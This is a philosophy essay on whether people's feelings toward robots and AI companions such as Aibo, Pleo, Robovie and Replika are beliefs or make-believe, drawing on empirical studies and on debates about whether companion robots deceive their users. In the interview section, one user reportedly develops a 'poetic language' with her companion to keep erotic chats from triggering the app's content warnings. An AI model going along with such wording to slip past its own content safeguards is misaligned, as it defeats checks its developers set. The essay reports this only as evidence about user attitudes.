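Sweeney says that owners build the character in their own minds, much as a child does with a teddy. If so, the dog is lonely because Marta imagines that it is, and her pity automatically fits. But a test that nobody can fail is not very informative. On the depiction account, she could be wrong. If the makers present charging as sleep, for example, the dog is asleep while she is at work, and she has no reason to worry about it, even within the fiction.

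An emotion can fit its object and still be improper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier on a battlefield, whose fear fits the danger but may be improper if he has an important task to do. If Marta is so preoccupied with the Aibo that she forgets to ring her mother, she has her priorities wrong, but her pity may still fit the story. The complaint that such pity is sentimental is related but separate.

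*The paradox(es) of pitying and fearing fictions* argues that people can pity fictional characters but cannot rationally fear them. This is plausible for Charles, since the slime cannot reach him. A person can rationally fear a heavy robot that is about to topple onto her, but that fear does not depend on make-believe, because she would also fear a toppling wardrobe. Pity for the robot does depend on make-believe, since pity needs somebody to pity and the robot is somebody only in the fiction.

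### People who act on their feelings

People have gone to some trouble to protect robots, and Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots as depictions*, think this is a problem for the depiction account. Emotions normally dispose people to act. Fear makes them want to get away, and compassion makes them want to console someone. Emotions about fiction do this much less. A viewer of *The Shining* may tense up but does not run out of the cinema. So if people's feelings about robots were fictional emotions, they should have similarly weak effects.

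Clark and Fischer imagine a woman called Amy who sees a forklift truck hit a man and injure his arm. She rushes to help him and calls an ambulance. If the truck hit the robot Asimo instead, they write, she would do neither, and would take her time telling whoever was responsible for it. Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that this is a guess about an invented case. They accept that Amy would probably call a technician rather than an ambulance, but think she might well feel an urge to rush over and help.

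Their evidence consists of cases in which people did more than feel sad. One is a workshop that Darling ran with Hannes Gassert at a conference in Geneva. Sweeney recounts that some participants physically shielded their Pleos from other members of their group. The participants all knew that the organisers had bought the robots to destroy them, but the organisers could persuade them to sacrifice only one.

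The workshop had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell why people refused. They may not have wanted to smash an expensive toy, or to look cruel in front of strangers. Sweeney also notes that asking people to "kill" a robot encourages them to think of it as alive. Still, it is difficult to imagine them shielding a toaster, or trying to spare it pain, as one participant did when she took out her Pleo's battery.

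The colonel who stopped the test of the mine-clearing robot is a more striking case because more was at stake: the robot was supposed to lose its legs to protect soldiers from losing theirs. Sweeney takes the story from a *Washington Post* article by Joel Garreau, and it reports only one man's reaction, but that reaction clearly led him to act, unlike Charles's fear.

Blatter and Weber-Guskar cite an experiment on switching robots off, by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, as a case of people holding back. Participants apologised to a pleading robotic cat. But an apology takes little effort, and someone can apologise and still turn the switch. Participants may also hesitate because they are surprised, or because they wonder whether the pleading is part of what the experimenters are testing. So hesitation alone does not show that anyone was seriously considering the robot's interests.

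Blatter and Weber-Guskar's most dramatic examples are soldiers who risked their lives to save robots and who held a funeral for a broken mine-disposal robot. The funeral is easy to understand as a ceremony for a character. It is harder to understand why someone would risk their life for a character, but a mine-disposal robot also protects the people who use it, so a soldier might have good reason to rescue one without thinking about its feelings.

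### Two explanations and a reply

Blatter and Weber-Guskar offer two ways to reconcile the depiction account with these cases. The first is that people may keep the machine and the character apart in their thinking but not in their emotions. Keeping them apart emotionally would be especially difficult when the robot is in the room and responds to the person. Several studies suggest that people feel more empathy for physically present robots than for simulated ones, and trust them more than robots on a screen.

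The second explanation is that people may be reacting to something simpler than a character. A robot's leg looks like a leg, and seeing a leg blown off is horrible, whether or not anyone imagines a creature that owns it. This would explain the colonel's reaction very well, but it fits Marta's case less well, since an Aibo alone in a flat has no visible injury.

The first explanation protects the depiction account, but it would leave people's emotions at odds with their beliefs. Blatter and Weber-Guskar describe the strong reactions as "emotional overreactions", which suggests that the people who have them know what the robot is, and so have consistent beliefs, but respond emotionally as if the story were true. The second explanation avoids this problem but makes the fictional overlay unnecessary, so it is not much use to Sweeney.

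Clark and Fischer reply that an emotion is real whatever its source, and that people do sometimes act on emotions about fiction. Clark, for example, says he yells "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. But yelling at a television requires no sacrifice and does not affect the film, so the example does little to explain why a colonel would cancel a military test.

A better reply is that people may do so little for fictional characters mainly because there is so little they can do. Radford mentions people who are so appalled by what is about to happen to a character that they close the book or leave the theatre, and thus avert the tragedy "in the only way we can". People can do more for a Pleo, such as picking it up and holding it out of reach, so acting on their feelings does not show that they have stopped making believe. Friend also denies that motivation separates emotions about fiction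 from emotions about real people, since some emotions about fiction move people to act, and some emotions about real people, such as admiration, may not.

This removes the conflict between make-believe and action, but it does not make every action sensible. A useful test is whether the person has a reason that she could still give after stepping out of the game. A participant who refuses to hit a Pleo robot dinosaur can say that she would hate doing it and that nothing important depends on hitting it. That is a good reason even though the dinosaur feels nothing, whereas "it would hurt" is a reason only within the game.

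The colonel is a harder case. If he stopped the test because he could not bear to watch, he was like someone who leaves a film that upsets him, except that he also ended the test for everyone else. His distress was real, but he had to weigh it against the safety of the soldiers the robot might protect. If he meant literally that the test was inhumane, he thought the robot was suffering, so he was not engaging in make-believe.

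### Feelings that nobody chose

Marta might object that she never decided to play a game. She came home, the Aibo wagged its tail, and she felt a rush of affection. The boys agreed to pretend that tree stumps were bears, but people's responses to robots are often involuntary.

Many responses to fiction also feel involuntary. Radford says that the tears people shed for Mercutio "are dragged from us". Walton also allowed for spontaneous imagining, in which a person feels more like a spectator than an author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that reading a novel does not feel like playing a game of make-believe, which people usually begin knowingly and willingly. Defenders of the make-believe account reply that, with practice, people can start such games quickly and without noticing. If so, make-believe is much harder to distinguish from an automatic reaction.

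Clark and Fischer think that responses to robots are only partly automatic, because not everyone is willing to play along. In one study, 97% of participants returned a robot's greeting and shook its hand. When the robot Smooth greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% responded. When a robotic wheelchair greeted people in a laboratory, only 40% did. These figures count against the view that everyone responds automatically. They are weaker evidence that people choose how to respond, because people also differ in whether they catch a yawn, which they don't choose.

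It may not matter much for the question of coherence. The less control people have over a reaction, the less it commits them to. Nobody asks the tennis player to justify his jump. If the Aibo falls downstairs and Marta gasps, she has not contradicted anything she believes about it. But she has also said goodnight to it every evening for four years. She could stop doing that, so it makes sense to ask why she does it.

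Involuntary feelings are more of a problem when they persist. The psychologist Paul Harris found that very young children are often overcome by fear of an imagined monster even when they know it is not real, whereas older children and adults can usually override such fears. If Marta spends her holiday picturing the Aibo alone in the flat and cannot stop, she is in much the same position as the young child, even if she has no false beliefs.

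### A character in the same room

Weston's explanation of why people do not try to save Mercutio does not work for robots. Weston attributes the audience's helplessness to "the kind of reality Mercutio has", not to how strong they are or where they are sitting. This affects what they can feel. A man who watches a real stabbing may later be ashamed that he was too cowardly to step in, but nobody can feel that shame about Mercutio.

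Participants in the Pleo workshop could step in, and some did. A participant who didn't could later feel ashamed of not stepping in. So people can have some feelings about robots that Weston thought they could not have about fiction.

A defender of the make-believe view can reply that people save the prop. If a girl snatches her doll from the fire, she saves a real doll and, in the game, rescues a baby, without confusing the two. Because a prop determines what is true in the game, anyone who can move or break it can change the story, whether the prop is a doll or a robot. Theatre audiences can't do this because they are kept away from the props.

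The participant who did nothing can also be ashamed without thinking that the Pleo suffered, perhaps because she watched someone break an object that the rest of her group cared about.

But a robot does more by itself than a doll does. If Marta's Aibo trips a visitor, the visitor is really hurt, and saying that the dog was only playing would not excuse it. Marta has to keep track of which events happen only in the story. She can usually do this by asking whether an event depends on the Aibo having a mind, as the dog's remorse does and the visitor's sprained ankle does not.

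### Toggling or layering

If Sweeney's "toggling" means strict alternation, it conflicts with Clark and Fischer's view that people engage with the character and appreciate the depiction at the same time. Their view makes Marta more coherent than Sweeney's does.

On the strict version, she takes the Aibo for a dog with feelings in the evening and for a machine the next morning. If both attitudes are beliefs, she changes her mind every night without learning anything new. If she is instead imagining a dog in the evening, she still believes that the Aibo is a machine, because people do not stop believing something when they stop thinking about it. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. In that case the two attitudes overlap, as Clark and Fischer say.

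Behaviour in theatres also suggests that people can keep both in mind. Radford borrows the philosopher O. K. Bouwsma's observation that spectators keep smoking and eating chocolates while they cry. They may also murmur "How marvellous!", which would be monstrous at a real death. Katherine Thomson-Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point about zombie films. If she stopped believing that the zombies were fictional, she would be too frightened to appreciate the special effects. Similarly, Marta can be touched when the Aibo tilts its head and also think that the engineers designed the neck well.

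Toggling still describes people's attention well. Clark and Fischer say people tend to stay immersed until something goes wrong. When an actor forgets a line or a stage light burns out, the audience suddenly notices the stage. Similarly, a robot's owner starts thinking about the battery when the robot freezes.

A robot may be working normally when its owner is about to make a bad decision, so no malfunction will remind her that it is a machine. If Marta considers turning down a job abroad so that her Aibo will not be lonely, she has to remind herself. Sweeney says that people can "screen off the fictional overlay" when they need to, and Marta needs to do so then. A person who had the right beliefs but never consulted them would pass the test of belief and still run her life as if the dog were real.

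### The promise and the sale

Suppose Marta promised the Aibo that she would never give it away. It is hard to see how this could bind her. Someone who receives a promise can normally hold the other person to it or release them from it, and the imagined dog can do neither except in the story. A promise to someone who has since died is different, because that person accepted it while alive, and nobody accepted Marta's promise to the Aibo. If she made the same promise to her daughter, who loves the Aibo, she would have a real obligation, but to her daughter rather than the Aibo.

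So when Marta sells the Aibo, she breaks a promise only in the game. Her affection could still have been serious, because people can be serious about a game while they are playing it without being bound by it afterwards. For example, a woman who plays a knight in a weekly role-playing game may swear never to leave her queen's side and still be free to move to another city.

Marta's conduct would be inconsistent if she had let the promise count against something important. Suppose she had turned down the job abroad only because she had promised to stay with the Aibo, then sold it a year later because her new flat was small. If the promise gave her a reason to refuse the job, it also gave her a reason not to sell the Aibo, and if it gave her no reason, she gave up the job for nothing. She could not defend herself by saying that the Aibo was a dog last year and is a machine now, since nothing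 about it has changed.

Her actual behaviour is much easier to defend. She says goodnight because she likes doing it. She could even leave work early because she enjoys the Aibo's company, since that reason is about her and would hold even if she never imagined that it was lonely. People often make sacrifices for fiction, such as queuing overnight for a book or flying abroad to see where a film was shot, and they can explain why without claiming that the characters exist.

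If she is confident that the Aibo feels nothing, selling it is consistent with her beliefs. She may still find it hard, especially if it is a newer robot that asks her not to sell it. She can also refuse the highest offer if the buyer wants the Aibo for spare parts and the thought of it in pieces upsets her. She would be giving up some money for her own peace of mind, as she might by refusing to sell her wedding ring to a jeweller who would melt it down.

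## Evidence on whether users believe or make believe

Marta's behaviour makes sense if she is confident that her Aibo feels nothing and only imagines that it is lonely. Some real owners may instead believe that their robots have feelings, while others may be unsure or may react before they have formed any view. Few of the relevant studies were designed to tell these groups apart, and several of the best-known are more than ten years old.

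### Robovie in the closet

The most detailed study of children is *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), from a time when robots could not hold much of a conversation unaided. The researchers introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot called Robovie. During a 15-minute session, Robovie shook hands, talked about the coral in an aquarium, asked the child to move a ball out of its way, and asked for a hug after a game of I Spy. In the middle of the next game, a second experimenter told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not finished its turn, and said it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

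An interviewer then questioned each child for 50 minutes. These are the percentages who clearly gave each answer:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

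Clark and Fischer base their suggestion that "Robovie" sometimes meant the character and sometimes the artifact on two of these results. They report that 60% of the children said Robovie had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. The second figure is slightly misleading because it counts everyone except the 11% who clearly said that a person could *not* sell Robovie, including any child who was undecided or gave a qualified answer.

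Children can consistently say that Robovie has feelings and that it can be sold, since people sell puppies, which also have feelings. The children should have objected to selling Robovie if they thought of it as a person, but they may have thought of it as more like an animal. If so, Clark and Fischer's explanation is unnecessary.

When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not commit to either answer. Kahn and colleagues speculate that such robots may be a new kind of being, and compare the question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. But a child might also say "in between" because they were thinking partly of the machine and partly of the character, or because they didn't know.

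The moral questions produced a similar pattern. Nearly all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. For Robovie, 54% said it would be wrong. A stricter test also required children to say that the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and to give a reason about fairness or harm. On this test, 31% passed for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. Friedman and Tasimi's suggestion that people see robots as genuine agents with limited moral worth fits these results at least as well as make-believe does.

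Some other answers are harder to interpret. The interviewer asked the children to imagine that aliens came to an Earth with no humans left, only robots like Robovie. 63% of the children said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell the robots, although hardly any had objected earlier to a person selling Robovie. Perhaps the word "can" in the earlier question made them think about what the law allows, while "all right" in the alien question made them think about morality. But the alien questions told a story, and the children may have sympathised with the robots as they would with the characters in any story. Kahn and colleagues wanted these questions to isolate what the children thought robots were owed, but the questions may have encouraged make-believe instead.

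A hidden operator was controlling Robovie. The interviewer told the children that another child had suspected this, and 81% of them disagreed. Some of their confidence in Robovie's intelligence therefore came from misleading evidence, which makes the study a poor guide to what children thought of the robots that existed in 2012. The operator's role is less of a problem when applying the findings to robots that run on language models, which can keep up a conversation without one.

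### Asking children whether they are pretending

Severson and Carlson (2010) asked whether children behave towards a robot *as* they would towards something with a mind, or only *as if* the robot had one. Clark had already argued in a 2008 talk that people who interact with robots enter a pretend space, much as they do at a play. Kahn and colleagues answered this objection with three reasons to think the children were not just pretending.

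They pointed out that the children largely stuck to their answers for an hour, even when the interviewer asked them to explain themselves, and that what the children said agreed with how they had behaved. Neither is very strong evidence that the children weren't pretending. Children can keep up a game for an hour, especially when the adults seem to be playing too, and a child who was pretending would probably speak and behave consistently within the game.

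Some of the children's explanations are stronger evidence of belief. When Robovie complimented the children on their shoes but wrongly called them orange, 58% did not correct it. One child explained after the interaction that they had only just met Robovie and did not want to embarrass it. A child who had only been playing along could have said so then.

Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 about Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, and about a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. If a child said that Pleo could feel a touch, for example, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children who attributed feelings to the stuffed animal were pretending, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo were not.

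This is the best direct evidence against make-believe in children, but it has two weaknesses. First, Pleo has touch sensors, so in a sense it really does detect a touch, and children can say that it can "feel" one without pretending. (This would not explain why they also said that they weren't pretending about Pleo's social and moral qualities.) Second, the phrase "have to pretend" is ambiguous. Children might say that they don't have to pretend about Pleo because it actually does things, such as wagging its tail, that they would have to imagine a stuffed dog doing.

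Children's ideas about robots also change with age, though not in a simple way. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, 4- and 5-year-olds seldom thought a robotic dog had biological properties, but did think it could perceive things and had psychological abilities. In another study, 5-year-olds said people have brains and robots do not, while 7- and 11-year-olds said a robot had a brain, though not quite like a human one. The 15-year-olds in the Robovie study were more sceptical than the younger children, but the study included no adults, so it cannot show whether scepticism keeps growing with age or peaks in the teenage years.

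Clark and Fischer think children treat robots as toys for make-believe from an early age but take years to understand fully how depictions work. Children recognise drawings of objects by about 18 months, understand how a scale model represents a room at 3 or 4, and do not distinguish fictional worlds from one another as adults do until they are at least 7. A 5-year-old who says a robot is sad may therefore not distinguish the robot from its character clearly enough for the statement to count as either belief or make-believe. Clark and Fischer also cite evidence that children who do more role play more readily attribute human qualities to robots. This suggests imagination is involved, but imaginative children might also be quicker to believe in what they have imagined.

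### Owners, viewers and passers-by

Evidence about adults is less direct because it mostly concerns what they wrote or how they reacted. For *Hardware companions?* (2003), Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman collected 6,438 postings from online forums about Aibo. They found references to Aibo as a technology (75%), as having mental states (60%) and as lifelike (49%), and to social rapport with it (59%).

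The first two figures add up to 135%, so at least 35% mentioned both technology and mental states. One owner wrote of being fascinated by the technology at first and later coming to see their Aibo, Spaz, as "more of a person". This is what we would expect if the make-believe and depiction accounts were right. But someone can mention Aibo's battery and still believe that Aibo has feelings, just as someone can mention their uncle's pacemaker and still believe that he has feelings.

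Kahn and colleagues' figure for moral standing is more useful. Only 12% of the postings suggested that Aibo had rights, deserved respect or could be blamed for anything. People who sincerely believed that their Aibos could suffer would presumably say more about how others ought to treat the robots. This favours make-believe over belief, but only weakly, because people on a forum for cat owners probably rarely discuss the rights of cats either.

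In a study that asked children directly about the robot dog Aibo and a live dog, 76% granted moral standing to Aibo and 86% to the live dog. One question was whether it would be OK to throw Aibo in the garbage. Kahn and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, concede that a child might also object to throwing away an expensive computer.

Other studies measured emotion. Clark and Fischer describe a 2013 experiment with two videos of Pleo. In one, a man fed and stroked the dinosaur. In the other, he punched it, choked it and banged its head on a table. People who watched the second video were more physiologically aroused, and reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man.

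Clark and Fischer argue that people feel pity and anger only towards sentient beings, so the viewers must have pitied the character rather than the machine. This does not follow, because some part of the viewers may have taken the robot itself to be sentient and pitied it for that reason. They may also have been angry with the real man, either for wrecking an expensive toy or for seeming to enjoy it. The experiment shows that a robot can prompt strong feelings in people who presumably know it is a machine, and every account except indifference can explain that.

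The same is true of a study in a children's hospital, where a robotic bear called Huggable chatted and played games with patients aged 3 to 10. The children expressed more joy and less sadness when the bear moved, whether in person or on video, than when it kept still. Clark and Fischer conclude that the children were responding to the character, but the children could also have been responding to a machine that is more entertaining when it moves.

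The greeting rates they cite (97% for Robovie, 78% for Smooth and 40% for the robotic wheelchair) are not quite comparable, because the 97% is the share of children who shook Robovie's hand. In the original results, 89% of the children gave at least a brief spoken reply, and 66% said more, such as asking Robovie how it was.

We can infer little from these figures about why people differ. The children had come to a university to meet a robot and had an experimenter beside them, while the people Smooth greeted were presumably on their way to a concert. The rates also can't distinguish belief from make-believe, because people who ignore a robot's greeting may also ignore a greeting from a person with a collecting tin.

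### Guilt towards an AI companion

The best recent evidence concerns AI companions rather than robots. De Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, interviewed six users of the companion app Replika and five users of ChatGPT. Each was interviewed twice, three to eight weeks apart, between June and October 2025. All of them considered their AI companion an important part of their lives. Three had a friendship with it and eight had a romantic relationship, and four of those eight were married to a human.

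The interviews were about what the philosopher Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes. These are people's natural responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show them, such as gratitude and resentment. If someone treads on my foot on a crowded bus, I may resent their apparent lack of concern for me until I realise that it was an accident. People can also have reactive attitudes towards themselves, such as guilt or remorse about how they have treated somebody.

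Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes, such as resentment, with the objective attitude, which people take towards someone they do not hold responsible. They may pity or even fight such a person, but they cannot quarrel with them. It makes no sense to resent a chair for being in the way, because a chair has no will.

Reactive attitudes are a promising test for belief. Someone who pities a robot may simply be absorbed in a story, but someone who feels guilty about neglecting it seems to think she has wronged somebody.

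Some of what the users said fits make-believe quite well. Tim was startled when his companion first said it was in love with him. He asked how it could know, and it replied that it just felt it. Tim wondered whether he should say this wasn't true, but told it that it was sweet instead. De Ruiter suggests that his ironic tone is a sign that he doesn't take everything in the relationship at face value.

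Sabrina liked having everything on her own terms without worrying about the other person, which would be selfish in a marriage but is reasonable if the other person is fictional. She was also more forgiving when ChatGPT forgot something than when her husband did. ChatGPT forgot because OpenAI had designed it that way, whereas her husband's forgetting suggested that he hadn't been paying attention. De Ruiter points out that this is not forgiveness, which requires thinking that somebody did wrong.

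These remarks show that the users knew they were dealing with software. Make-believe requires this knowledge, but other attitudes do too. A person who thought of the companion as just a pleasant service could also enjoy having no one else's needs to consider. Adele once told her companion, "You're here to make me happy", which sounds more like something a customer would say than a reader of fiction.

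Other findings fit make-believe less well. John, who works in IT, felt guilty when he fell asleep before telling his companion about his day. Lisa, a student, felt guilty about ordering ChatGPT to summarise an article, because she would not treat a friend like that. She didn't thank it either, because her free account limited how many messages she could send.

Chloe coaxed her companion into an erotic conversation, although the app kept displaying warnings about the content. The next morning she had what she called a "moral hangover" and apologised to the companion for pushing its boundaries. De Ruiter argues that obligations to a fictional character would be out of place, and that users sometimes treat a companion as something close to a real other, neither a tool nor a character.

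This seems right as a description of how the relationship felt to Chloe, but it does not rule out make-believe. People can apologize and feel guilty as part of a game. Someone who lets a virtual pet starve may feel a pang of guilt without believing that an animal has died. It is harder to explain why Chloe still felt bad the next morning, though people sometimes brood overnight about a novel.

Her later behaviour is also difficult to interpret. She and the companion developed a poetic language that let them have erotic conversations without setting off the warnings. This would have been a strange thing to do after apologising if she thought the warnings expressed the companion's own wishes. She may have decided that the app was imposing the limits on both of them. According to de Ruiter, she found it hard to distinguish what the companion wanted from what the app allowed.

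Lisa came closest to stating what she believed. She said she reminds herself that the companion won't feel bad, then that it probably won't, then that it "really won't feel that bad", and finally that she is just imagining it. De Ruiter takes these hedges to show that Lisa is more deeply involved than one would expect with a fiction. That may be so, but "not that bad" is a common phrase and some of the interview transcripts are translations, so the word "that" is weak evidence. It is more revealing that she has to remind herself at all. Sweeney allows for this, admitting that it can take effort to separate the character from the machine.

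Lisa's guilt might also be about herself. Someone who gets used to barking orders at a "friend" may worry about what kind of friend she is, even if nobody suffers. De Ruiter accepts that this explains part of Lisa's guilt, but thinks some of it is about the companion, since she consoles herself with the thought that the companion won't mind.

Several other remarks sound more like alief than belief or make-believe. Alief is an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Chloe said that her brain "bypasses the understanding of what it is". Emma said that her body reacts when her companion's voice sounds hurt. John had expected to feel in control because he could always switch the companion off, but found that his emotions made this much harder than he had thought.

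But alief does not explain everything they did. When Chloe's companion said something hurtful, she could have pressed a button to get a different reply. She refused, and said she would never be able to do it because she felt she was speaking with someone. This was a considered policy rather than a reflex. A committed role-player might also refuse because changing the reply would spoil the story, but Chloe did not give that reason.

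The interviews therefore make it unlikely that every devoted user is calmly making believe all the time. They don't show that these users believe their companions have feelings, and most of the users said things that suggest they don't. It seems more likely that people's attitudes shift, and that some have no settled attitude. Faults in the software sometimes pushed users back towards the objective attitude, as when Sabrina thought about memory limits. If memory faults have this effect, companions that forget less will push users back less often.

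Eleven people are too few to generalise much from, as de Ruiter acknowledges. They volunteered because they had close relationships with AI companions, so the sample leaves out casual users. The interviewer also asked them directly whether they ever felt guilty, which may have made guilt seem more important than it was. None of the companions had a robot body. A robot sitting silently in the corner might make its owner feel guiltier about ignoring it, or its battery light might remind her that it is a machine.

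### Why the question is hard to ask

Interviewing or surveying more people would help only if the questions were clear. Clark and Fischer find that the well-known survey comparing a robot's mind with those of a baby and a frog used an ambiguous name, as the questions put to the children did. People rated the robot Kismet after reading a description in which "he" engages people and delivers his own signals. Clark and Fischer say that this describes the character, and that people would have given different ratings if asked whether Kismet's machinery felt hunger or fear.

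They are probably right, and the same difficulty would affect a survey asking whether chatbots are conscious. A "yes" could mean that the software has experiences, that the persona has them in the story, or just that the chatbot talks as if it did. Adding "literally" would make the question clearer. But it might also lead respondents to think that the sensible answer is no, and some people who half-believe in their companion's feelings would be embarrassed to say yes.

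People may not know the answer to even a clear question about how they regard a robot. Matthew Rueben, another commentator on the depiction account, suspects that people may find it difficult to reflect on whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, or may not reflect on it at all. He adds that their responses could depend greatly on how much time and effort they put into reflecting.

Clark and Fischer's point that people stay immersed without fresh effort at each step doesn't resolve this worry about evidence. A reader can be immersed in a novel without reflecting and still say afterwards that it was fiction, because the cover labels it as fiction, whereas a robot has no such label. In their original paper, Clark and Fischer warned that distinguishing the machine from the character is different from answering questions about the distinction. If so, people's answers are weak evidence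 both for and against the depiction account.

Behavioural evidence does not depend on what people can report, but it is open to too many interpretations. Kahn and colleagues imagine a minister who preaches about God's love every Sunday but has had serious doubts for years. In public, he speaks and acts as a believer would. They doubt that many people will treat robots this way, but it might happen. An owner who began by humouring her robot might still be doing so ten years later, and nobody, perhaps including her, would be able to tell whether she believed it had a mind.

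Christoph Bartneck objects more generally that the depiction account involves so many concepts, including several kinds of depiction, character and authority, that testing them all in one experiment would be impractical. He would like theories of human–robot interaction to make precise predictions, ideally in mathematical form.

The demand for mathematics seems excessive, since few theories in social psychology would meet it. An experiment could also test the account's central claim, that people distinguish a robot from the character it depicts, without settling how many kinds of depiction there are. Bartneck's complaint is fairer about willingness to play, because the account seems compatible with any proportion of people refusing.

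### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would give people a reason to act on what they believe outside the game. Each participant could live for a month with a talking robot puppy that often says it is afraid of the dark. At the end, the experimenter would explain that the puppy will spend the weekend in a dark cupboard, switched on unless the participant gives up some of her payment to have it switched off. Otherwise, that money would go to an animal shelter.

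A participant who believes that the puppy would be frightened has a reason to pay. One who is making believe can agree that, in the story, the puppy is afraid of the dark, and still prefer to help real dogs. Someone who thinks it slightly possible that the puppy has feelings might pay a little. The amount would therefore roughly show how seriously people take the puppy's feelings, which a yes-or-no question does not.

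Some people might pay only to avoid being upset. The experimenter could check for this by telling half the participants that they will hear the puppy whimper over a speaker, and the other half that nobody will hear it. If people pay mainly when they expect to hear the whimpering, they are probably protecting themselves from an automatic reaction. If they pay just as much when nobody will hear it, belief is a better explanation.

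The experimenter could also explain to some participants, before they choose, how the puppy produces its remarks about the dark. On the make-believe account, participants already think the fear is imaginary, so the explanation should make little difference to what they pay. It should make more difference to people who had mistaken the remarks for reports of real fear. The experimenter would need to measure payments rather than affection, because the explanation might spoil the game and make people less fond of the puppy.

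Finally, some participants should spend the month with a puppet that says the same things through a hidden speaker. Clark and Fischer put robots in the same category as puppets, so they should expect similar results for both. Severson has already made this kind of comparison with children. The radio station KNKX (2013) reported that Severson had recruited 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9 to play with Pleo and with a floppy dinosaur puppet.

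Yochanan Bigman and colleagues suggest that the more mind people see in a robot, the less likely they are to treat it as a depiction. An experimenter could test this by making some robot puppies more talkative than others. If the suggestion is right, people should pay more for a talkative puppy even when nobody will hear it whimper.

A participant in this experiment might pay to look kind in front of the experimenter, so she should be able to choose in private. A believer might not accept the explanation, particularly if the puppy runs on a language model and even its makers can't say exactly why it mentioned the dark. A month is also short compared with the years that some people spend with an Aibo. Despite these limits, the results could count against make-believe, which a study showing that people feel sorry for Pleo could not do.

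## Does a robot that invites pretence deceive its user?

If Marta only imagines that her Aibo is lonely, it is hard to say what anyone has deceived her about. She knows it is a machine and would say so if asked. But many writers on robot ethics think companion robots are deceptive, and some think that people who get real comfort from one must have fooled themselves.

### The make-believe defence

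To deceive someone is, roughly, to lead them to believe something false. Unlike a lie, deception has to succeed. A man who phones his wife from the pub and says he is still at the office has lied, but if she hears the pub in the background and doesn't believe him, he has not deceived her.

Many philosophers hold that a deceiver must intend to create a false belief. This section starts with a simpler definition that leaves out intention. A robot deceives its user if its appearance, its behaviour or its maker's claims about it lead her to a false belief. On this definition, some deception is accidental and some may be harmless.

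The make-believe defence of companion robots then runs as follows:

1. A robot deceives its user about its feelings only if it leads her to believe, falsely, that it has them.
2. A user who knowingly pretends that the robot has feelings does not believe that it has them.
3. So the robot does not deceive that user about its feelings.

The argument is valid, but a user who knows that her robot feels nothing may still have false beliefs about how well it understands her or who can hear what she tells it. The argument also applies only to people who really are pretending. Sweeney thinks users create a fictional overlay, which would make the second premise true of them, but the interviews with devoted chatbot users suggest that some people's attitudes are less settled.

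### Delusion and sentimentality

Sparrow (2002) argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* that lonely older people could benefit significantly from a robot pet only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal. In effect, he denied that the second premise describes anyone who benefits much from a robot pet. At the time, Sony was advertising Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and several researchers had proposed robot pets as company for lonely older people.

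The argument starts from the claim that people can love a pet only if they believe that it loves them back and that its frolicking at the door shows real happiness. Sparrow accepts that owners consciously know that Aibo is a robot. So if they love it as they would a dog, and not as they might love a car, they must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs about it.

This inference wrongly assumes that only a belief could explain the affection. Readers are fond of characters who cannot love them back, and alief would explain a rush of warmth at a wagging tail without a hidden belief. Sparrow could reply that fondness for a character in a novel isn't the same as love for a dog. That may be true, but owners who say they love their Aibos may be describing a different kind of affection rather than revealing a delusion.

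Sparrow's moral claims are milder than the phrase "morally deplorable sentimentality" suggests. He thinks people have only a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that an owner who breaks it may be foolish rather than unethical. He criticises designers more strongly, arguing that they act wrongly if they intend or can foresee that people will form attachments based on false beliefs. He does not object to a robot dog as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top, and suspects that most of Aibo's roughly 90,000 buyers thought they were getting a cool toy.

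*In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) extended the argument to aged care and gave a better reason for caring about delusion. Most people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them, which is why most of us would refuse to spend our lives in a machine that gave us a convincing illusion of a better life. A resident who is happy because she thinks a robot cares about her doesn't have what she wanted, even if she never finds out.

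This reason does not apply to someone who is making believe, because she does not think she has acquired a friend. Sparrow and Sparrow discuss her case in a footnote. They accept that robots might amuse and amaze people who are under no illusion. They compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. Their claim that such people will not gain much is empirical, and they offer little evidence for it.

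In the 2002 paper, Sparrow also imagines an older person who knows that such a machine's illusions are illusions and prefers them to a drab room in a nursing home. He thinks few people would find this an acceptable response to her situation. Many would probably agree with him, but nobody is deceiving her. The objection is that too little in her life is real, and it would apply equally if she spent all day reading novels because nobody visited.

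In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) responds to the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental. Being sentimental here means misrepresenting the world in order to indulge in certain feelings. Rodogno draws on the paradox of fiction to argue that such affection need not involve misrepresentation. If people can be moved by Anna Karenina without misrepresenting anything, an owner can be moved by a robot seal in the same way.

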